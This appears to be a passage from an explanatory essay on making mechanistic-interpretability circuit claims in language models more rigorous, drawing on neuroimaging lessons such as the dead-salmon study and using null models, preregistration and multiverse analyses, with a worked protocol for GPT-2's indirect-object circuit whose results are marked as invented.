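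This problem goes beyond misplacing a brain region's boundary, since a misplaced boundary still encloses physical tissue that another team can scan. But two teams that train separate autoencoders on the same model may have no matching features to compare. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that individual features can differ between training runs while the larger subspaces they occupy remain similar, so claims about subspaces may be safer than claims about single features.

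Patching can create a connection while testing for it. DCM doesn't have this risk, because a DCM analysis can misdescribe the connections in a brain but can't create one.

### Which lessons carry over?

Full access removes most errors of measurement, but it doesn't tell researchers which units to study or what those units do.

| Lesson from neuroscience | Does it transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
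| Differences in blood flow can reverse the apparent direction of influence | No | Researchers read activations directly and know the order of computation |
| Movement, heartbeat and breathing can create false connections | No | Language models have no counterpart |
| An unmeasured part may influence the others | In part | Researchers can record everything, but they often leave MLPs or attention patterns out of the explanation |
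| Repeated studies may disagree | In part | The same prompt gives the same activations, but a new set of prompts may give a different circuit |
| Silencing one part disturbs others | In part | The problem remains, but researchers can freeze later components to measure how much they contribute |
| A part can matter without having the proposed role | In full | Ablation measures the effect of a change, which several roles could explain |
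| The choice of units needs its own evidence | In full | Learned features make the choice harder |

Where a lesson from neuroimaging applies only in part to language models, circuit researchers have less excuse than neuroscientists for leaving the question open. They can silence a component of GPT-2 on an ordinary computer to check whether a signal passes through it, which neuroscientists scanning human volunteers usually can't do with a brain region.

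## Which safeguards would strengthen a circuit claim?

Researchers can check a circuit claim in several ways. Each guards against a particular error, and a circuit can pass one check but fail another.

| Safeguard | Error it addresses | Tried on circuits? |
|---|---|---|
| Null models | The method returns an explanation even when there is no mechanism | Yes, with random circuits; tests with random networks have mostly involved probes |
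| Confidence sequences | The researcher stops collecting data when the score looks good | Yes |
| Graph contract | Two studies use the same words for different measurements | Only proposed |
| Recovery tests | The procedure picks the wrong explanation even when the right one is on the list | Yes, in general benchmarks |
| Preregistration | The researcher changes the test after seeing the result | Yes, in a few studies |
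| Varying the analysis | The result depends on one set of choices | Yes |
| Many analysts | The result depends on who did the analysis | Apparently not |
| Reporting every survivor | The researcher presents one of several tied explanations as the only one | Yes, in tiny networks |

### The dead salmon

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A type of analysis common at the time found parts of the scan that seemed to respond to the photographs.

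The problem was the number of tests. A typical fMRI scan divides the image into about 130,000 small cubes, called voxels, and researchers test each one. With a threshold of p < 0.001, about 130 voxels would pass by chance. The simplest correction divides the overall threshold by the number of tests, so 0.05 becomes about 0.0000004 for each voxel.

Circuit searches run many tests too. If a researcher tested all 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small at p < 0.001, about 32 edges with no effect would pass by chance. Most circuit methods rank edges by the size of their effect and don't calculate p-values, so the correction for multiple comparisons rarely applies directly. But researchers can copy the experiment's design by running the whole analysis on something that can't contain the mechanism.

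### Random networks as a null

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this idea into a statistical test. The researcher makes B null networks, for example by giving the original network random weights, and applies the same method to each. Then:

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed one) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 null networks score at least as high as the real one, p is (3 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 0.040. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen threshold, however few null networks there are. Using few null networks only limits how low p can go. With 20, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

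The paper tried the test on probes, using 100 null networks each time. In one experiment, researchers trained a probe on each layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the same layer in randomly reinitialised models. A random network still preserves some information about which words it received, and a probe can learn that some words are more common in positive reviews.

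A second experiment used the probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, and only BERT's middle layers beat the null networks. A third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from activations in Pythia-160m, a small open model. Its null networks kept the original word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer. Those embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the final layer. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than that, so training had added something that the null networks lacked.

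A failed test shows that the probe's accuracy is no evidence that training put the information in the layer, though the information may still be there. A circuit can also pass and be incomplete. In the network with two pathways to one answer, the circuit containing only A is perfectly faithful and could beat any number of random networks, but it leaves out half the mechanism. The choice of null also matters, because randomising one block of layers tests whether that block contributes, while shuffling the labels tests whether the probe could do as well with meaningless answers.

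Random networks are also a weak null for circuits. A GPT-2 with random weights has no consistent preference for the right name, so there is no behaviour for a circuit to explain. Comparing a circuit with other circuits in the same trained model is usually more informative.

### Testing six published circuits

Shi and colleagues made that comparison in 2024. They started from three properties that an ideal circuit should have: it does the task as well as the full model, the model can't do the task without it, and it has no unnecessary edges. They turned these into three strict tests:

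- Equivalence: the circuit should score higher than the full model on about half the inputs, give or take 10 percentage points.
- Independence: after the researcher removes the circuit, the remaining network's score on an input should reveal nothing about the full model's score on it.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researcher has added to the circuit.

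They applied the tests to two compiled circuits and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. The four were the indirect-object circuit; an induction circuit, which continues a repeated pattern (if "Dursley" appeared earlier, it completes "Durs" with "ley"); a greater-than circuit, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year; and a docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in a Python function's description.

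Two more lenient tests compared the circuit with random circuits. A circuit passes the sufficiency test if it is more faithful than at least 90% of the random circuits. It passes the partial necessity test if removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size.

| Test | Compiled (both) | Induction | Indirect object | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
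| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Removal does more damage than removing random edges from outside the circuit | Not reported | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Removal does more damage than removing random edges from the whole model | Not reported | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The docstring circuit's minimality result is unclear because the paper's main text lists it as a pass, while an appendix lists only the induction and compiled circuits as passing.

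None of the four discovered circuits matched its full model. The indirect-object circuit came closest, but it beat GPT-2 on only 24% of sentences. Shi and colleagues could also remove about 20% of the indirect-object circuit's edges, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness.

In tests of sufficiency, the indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits 90% the size of the full model. This is weak evidence, because a random circuit fails if it omits a single essential edge, and even a very large random circuit will probably omit at least one. The comparison shows only that the edges were not picked at random.

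In their removal tests, Shi and colleagues replaced activations with values from a corrupted sentence. Oddly, removing the indirect-object or greater-than circuit this way did more damage than removing everything. The effect disappeared when they used zeros instead. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by.

The equivalence and independence tests also have weaknesses. A circuit passes either test unless the data show that it fails, so testing it on fewer inputs makes it more likely to pass. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass. The equivalence test also counts only how often the circuit outperforms the full model, so a circuit that was far too confident on half the sentences and wrong on the other half could pass.

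Later work refines two of these tests. *Query Circuits* (2025) found that random circuits scored about 0.1 to 0.2 for faithfulness on two multiple-choice benchmarks, so a score of 0.15 there is no better than chance. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of minimality. The weakest requires only one component to be essential, while a stronger kind requires every component to be. Even the stronger kind can miss unnecessary edges, because two edges that cancel each other out may each look essential when a researcher removes only one. Shi and colleagues' test has the same limitation because it removes one edge at a time.

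### Checking the score while it comes in

Researchers often watch a score as the results arrive and stop when it looks convincing, which makes lucky results more likely to reach publication. An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that they fixed the sample size beforehand. For a score between 0 and 1, the simplest formula for that size is:

n = log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the margin of error and δ is the chance that the error exceeds ε. Setting both to 0.05 requires 738 tests, and the guarantee no longer holds if the researcher uses interim results to decide when to stop.

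*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) used confidence sequences, which have a 95% chance of being right at every sample size at once, so a researcher can check the results as often as they like. It tried them on five indirect-object circuits of 3 to 13 heads. For the largest circuit, copying the 13 heads' activations from the clean sentence into the corrupted run restored an estimated 97% of the model's preference. Establishing that the true figure was at least 90% took 102 tests, compared with 1,875 using an older, more conservative type of confidence sequence.

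The circuit of three heads reached the same standard after 110 tests, and the three sizes in between took 104 to 118. Confidence sequences can show that each score is accurate, but they can't show which circuit describes GPT-2. Asiaee likewise describes the method as solving estimation, not identification.

### Saying what the graph represents

A researcher can draw many different graphs of one transformer. *A Path Already Walked* therefore proposes a "graph contract" that states which components are the nodes, how measured effects become edges, which prompts the graph covers, which null model it is compared with and which behaviour it should predict.

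The contract also covers what to do with negative effects, whether edges keep their direction, and how strong an effect must be to count as an edge. The null model should keep the features of the graph that are not in dispute. Suppose a researcher claims that GPT-2's most connected heads form a tightly linked core. Heads with many connections will often be linked to each other by chance, so a fair null would be a set of random graphs in which each head keeps its number of connections and edges still run from earlier layers to later ones.

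The paper proposes a first experiment with attention heads as nodes and patching effects as edges. The circuit claim fails if the graph does not differ from the null, or if it predicts patching results on new prompts no better than a simple count of components. Nobody ran the experiment for the paper, so the contract is only a proposal.

There is some evidence that circuit comparisons should be repeated with different ways of selecting heads. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step in simple logical proofs. They compared circuits from an ordinary model with those from a model in which 75% of the weights were zero. The two models seemed to share most of their important heads when a fixed rule selected the top ten, but the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties between equally scored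 heads at random. The fixed rule had probably been choosing the same heads from each tie, creating overlap that didn't reflect a similarity between the models.

A circuit claim should also specify the kind of intervention it covers. Asiaee tested a simplified version of a network that reads handwritten digits by swapping some of its internal values between images. The simplified version agreed with the original network 99% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% when the chance was 50%.

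### Can the procedure recover the right answer?

A DCM researcher can check a planned analysis before using it on a real scan. Stephan and colleagues describe the method: simulate data from a model with a known mechanism, add a realistic amount of noise and see whether DCM infers that mechanism. Doing this for every candidate shows which ones the analysis confuses. Here are some invented results for the three models of V1 and V5, with 100 simulated scans from each:

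| Model that produced the scans | Stronger connection wins | Direct input wins | Both effects win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention strengthens the connection | 90 | 6 | 4 |
| Attention drives V5 directly | 40 | 55 | 5 |
| Attention does both | 30 | 10 | 60 |

When the first model produced the scan, the analysis selects it 90% of the time. But the analysis selects that model 160 times in total, and in 70 of those cases another model produced the scan. If the three models were equally likely to begin with, selecting the first would be correct only 56% of the time.

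Planted-circuit benchmarks apply this idea to discovery methods in general. A study of one behaviour could go further by planting a circuit for each rival explanation of that behaviour and running its own analysis on all of them. Recovering planted circuits can establish only what Stephan and colleagues call face validity, which is success on simulations. They distinguish it from predictive validity, which requires agreement with independent measurements such as electrode recordings.

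### Fixing the pass mark in advance

Psychologists adopted preregistration after many published findings failed to replicate. Researchers write down their hypothesis, analysis and standard for success before seeing the data, so they can't quietly lower the standard later.

A few interpretability studies now set their tests in advance. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), which studied sign errors in mathematics, made six predictions for each model. Before calculating any results on the held-out data, the researchers fixed the data split, the layers to test and the passing threshold for each prediction. They stored the plan in a system that records when files change, and they reported failures as well as successes.

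*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) makes a good case for fixed pass marks, because three of its most useful findings came from missing one. One finding was that, late in training, attribution patching tended to give lower scores to edges with larger measured effects. Without a fixed pass mark, the researchers might have explained away the poor result.

Preregistration is harder to enforce for language models than for brain scans. A neuroscientist can register a plan before scanning anyone, but GPT-2 is already on thousands of computers, so a researcher could privately run the experiment, see the result and then register a plan to find it. Testing the circuit on held-out prompts written by someone else would help.

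A plan can also commit a researcher to the wrong measure. *Explanation Multiplicity* preregistered a comparison between how often circuit descriptions disagreed and how often the circuits behaved differently. The descriptions disagreed more, as predicted, but among circuits of equal size, the gap fell below the preregistered threshold at six of the ten sizes. The paper reported both results, as researchers should when a registered test turns out to be misleading.

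### Seventy teams, one set of scans

Preregistration fixes one analysis, but another competent researcher might have registered a different one. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues tested how much this matters in a 2020 study. *fMRI data of mixed gambles* describes their scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles. Seventy teams then analysed the same scans and answered yes or no to nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions.

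The teams often disagreed. *The Failure of Blobology* reports that, across the nine hypotheses, the share of the 70 teams answering yes ranged from 6% (4 teams) to 84% (59 teams). For five hypotheses, it was between 22% and 37%, so whether a study reported an effect would have depended heavily on which team did it. The teams' maps of active voxels also overlapped very little.

*fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* describes a similar study of a method that measures blood oxygen with light shone through the scalp. At least 80% of the 38 groups agreed on five of seven hypotheses. But agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Most groups agreed that some effects were absent even though the organisers expected them to be real, although those effects had weaker support in earlier research.

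No many-analyst study of a circuit appears to have been published. The closest equivalent is a multiverse analysis, in which one researcher runs every reasonable combination of settings. *Explanation Multiplicity* did this for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. European law requires makers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work, and the paper was written because circuits might serve as evidence. The study varied seven choices, including the search method, the ablation value, the output measure and the sample of sentences, and ran 15,840 combinations. Fixed code then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers mattered and how widely the behaviour was spread.

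Two combinations that both produced a statement disagreed 73% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of those combinations, was that the behaviour lay in many components of the early layers. The next most common was that it lay in a few components of the late layers. Fixing the output measure reduced disagreement more than fixing any other single choice, but only to 59%. Changing the sample of sentences had very little effect.

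Much of the disagreement came from circuit size. Among circuits of the same size, statements about layers alone disagreed 27% of the time for real circuits and 38% for random ones. When all sizes were pooled, full statements disagreed more often for real circuits than for random ones (73% against 68%). The paper treats this reversal as an artefact of size, because random circuits with 1,000 or more edges touch every component and so always produce the same statement.

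The 73% is best treated as a rough figure, because more than half the combinations produced no circuit that met the required standard, and one output measure supplied 52% of those that did. The grid also gives equal weight to choices that aren't equally sensible. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* points out that multiverse analysis treats every version as correct. Changing the ablation value can also change the question, so some of these disagreements aren't contradictions. But the 27% is harder to dismiss, and a researcher who ran only one combination would not have seen it.

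### A protocol for the indirect-object circuit

The example below shows how one study could combine these safeguards. Its steps are a proposal that combines the two fields, and all its results are invented.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how GPT-2 small completes "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to". Before running anything, they register the sentences, the output measure (logit difference) and the pass marks. They write 30 templates, each with the names in both orders, and give ten to a colleague to keep until the end. They will ablate edges rather than whole heads, replacing each edge's activation with its average over sentences with three different names, and they will treat MLPs as optional parts of the circuit. To pass, a circuit needs a faithfulness between 0.8 and 1.2 for each name order separately, so that averaging can't hide a bad score on one order. They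 will also search for a circuit in each order separately, to test whether the model handles both in the same way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* finds that the usual workflow averages over all the sentences and assumes, without checking, that the model handles them in the same way.

Next, they state the rival explanations:

- Name: heads in the middle layers pass on which name was repeated, and later heads avoid that name.
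- Place: the middle heads pass on where the repeated name first stood, and later heads avoid that place.
- Counting: late heads lower a name's score each time it appears, so the name that appears twice loses. The middle heads play no part.

All three give "Anna" on ordinary sentences. To tell them apart, the researcher copies the middle heads' outputs from a different sentence, one about Lucy and Paul. In one version of that sentence Lucy, who is named first, gives the book, and in the other Paul does.

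| Explanation | Copied from "… Lucy gave" | Copied from "… Paul gave" |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Preference mostly disappears | Preference mostly disappears |
| Place | Model switches to Tom | Model still prefers Anna |
| Counting | Model still prefers Anna | Model still prefers Anna |

Under the name explanation, the copied signal steers later heads away from Lucy or Paul, neither of whom is in the original sentence. Under the place explanation, the signal from Lucy's sentence marks the first name, which in the original sentence is Anna. If the original logit difference is 3.5, the registered plan could define "switches" as a difference below −1, "mostly disappears" as between −1 and 1, and "still prefers" as above 2.5. A value between 1 and 2.5 would count against all three. The researcher sets the second column aside for the final test.

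The researcher runs the recovery test before any work on GPT-2. She plants each explanation in ten small transformers, and a colleague runs the analysis without knowing which model contains which explanation. Suppose the analysis identifies nine of the name models, eight of the place models and only five of the counting models. Failing to find counting in GPT-2 would then mean little, so the researcher improves the analysis and repeats the test on newly planted models until it identifies at least eight of each.

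The researcher then runs 60 searches on GPT-2, covering every combination of two methods, three circuit sizes, two ablation values and five samples of sentences. Suppose 50 of the resulting circuits pass the faithfulness test, and patching supports the place explanation in 41 of those, the counting explanation in six and the name explanation in three. The researcher reports all these numbers, including the ten failures, and breaks them down by circuit size and ablation value.

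Next, the researcher compares each of the 41 place circuits with two nulls. The first consists of 100 random circuits of the same size. If none is as faithful as the real circuit, p is 1/101, or about 0.0099. The second is harder to beat, and consists of circuits that the same method found for 20 other tasks. It is needed because Li and Subramani found that removing another task's circuit could do almost as much damage as removing the right one. Suppose two of the 20 are as faithful as the largest place circuits, so p is about 0.14 for those. The largest place circuits could then consist mostly of parts that GPT-2 needs for any task, so the researcher drops them, leaving 28.

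The colleague hands over the ten remaining templates only at this point. The researcher tests the 28 circuits on them and runs the second patching experiment for the first time. Suppose 24 circuits pass and fall into two groups, one relying on heads in layer 7 and the other on heads in layer 8. The researcher then ablates each group in the full model, because choosing the group with the slightly higher score would repeat the mistake from the two-pathway network. If removing either group alone changes little but removing both destroys the preference, the explanation should include both. If the experiments can't settle the question, the paper should present both circuits.

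The final claim might be: "For sentences of these kinds, GPT-2 small uses the position of the repeated name. Two groups of heads can carry this information, and 24 of 60 analyses passed every test. Six supported counting instead." This claim is less striking than a diagram of one circuit, but another team would know exactly how to try to disprove it.

### What it costs

Most of these safeguards take little compute for a model as small as GPT-2. Shi and colleagues' software can test hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on one graphics card. One ACDC search took 8 minutes, so 60 would take 8 hours, although searches for larger circuits could take much longer. Many null models need no training. The researcher can shuffle the labels or randomly rotate the activations at one layer, using the compute of a single run or less.

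Planting circuits is the step that takes the most work. Tan and colleagues planted only eight of the 30 circuits they attempted. At that rate, producing the protocol's 30 models would take about 110 attempts. A laboratory studying a large model might reasonably run the recovery test on a small one, although the result would be weaker evidence about the large model.

Researchers also have to decide whether the protocol is worth the delay. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses rather than test them. That seems right. Wang and colleagues discovered backup heads because an ablation did much less damage than they expected, and nobody could have registered that in advance. Exploratory studies could just hold out some prompts, report how many things they tried, and call the result a hypothesis. This becomes a problem when later papers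 cite the hypothesis as an established circuit.

### Is usefulness a better test?

Some researchers would skip most of these checks and ask whether an explanation has a practical use, such as stopping a model from giving harmful answers. This is the better test for an engineer who only wants the behaviour to stop. It is also harder to game than faithfulness, because researchers can check directly whether the resulting change to the model works on new prompts.

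A claim that a circuit is useful still needs to be tested against a null model. If an intervention based on the circuit reduces harmful answers by 30%, a random intervention of the same strength might reduce them by 25%. As the title of *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* suggests, finding where a model makes an error doesn't guarantee that a researcher can correct it there. Researchers can also change a model's answers without finding its usual mechanism, as Makelov and colleagues did when they patched a direction that GPT-2 did not normally use. A successful intervention is therefore weak evidence for a mechanism unless researchers also used the explanation to predict which interventions would fail.

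A more worrying objection is that the safeguards could make weak claims look strong. Shi and colleagues warn that researchers could misuse their tests by trying different versions until one passes, and that a pass could give developers false confidence in a wrong explanation. A published list of checks makes such misuse easier, because researchers know what a circuit has to pass. Preregistration limits the problem but can't remove it, since the researcher still chooses the rivals and the interventions. Asking a sceptic to choose some of them would be a stronger safeguard and would take almost no extra work.
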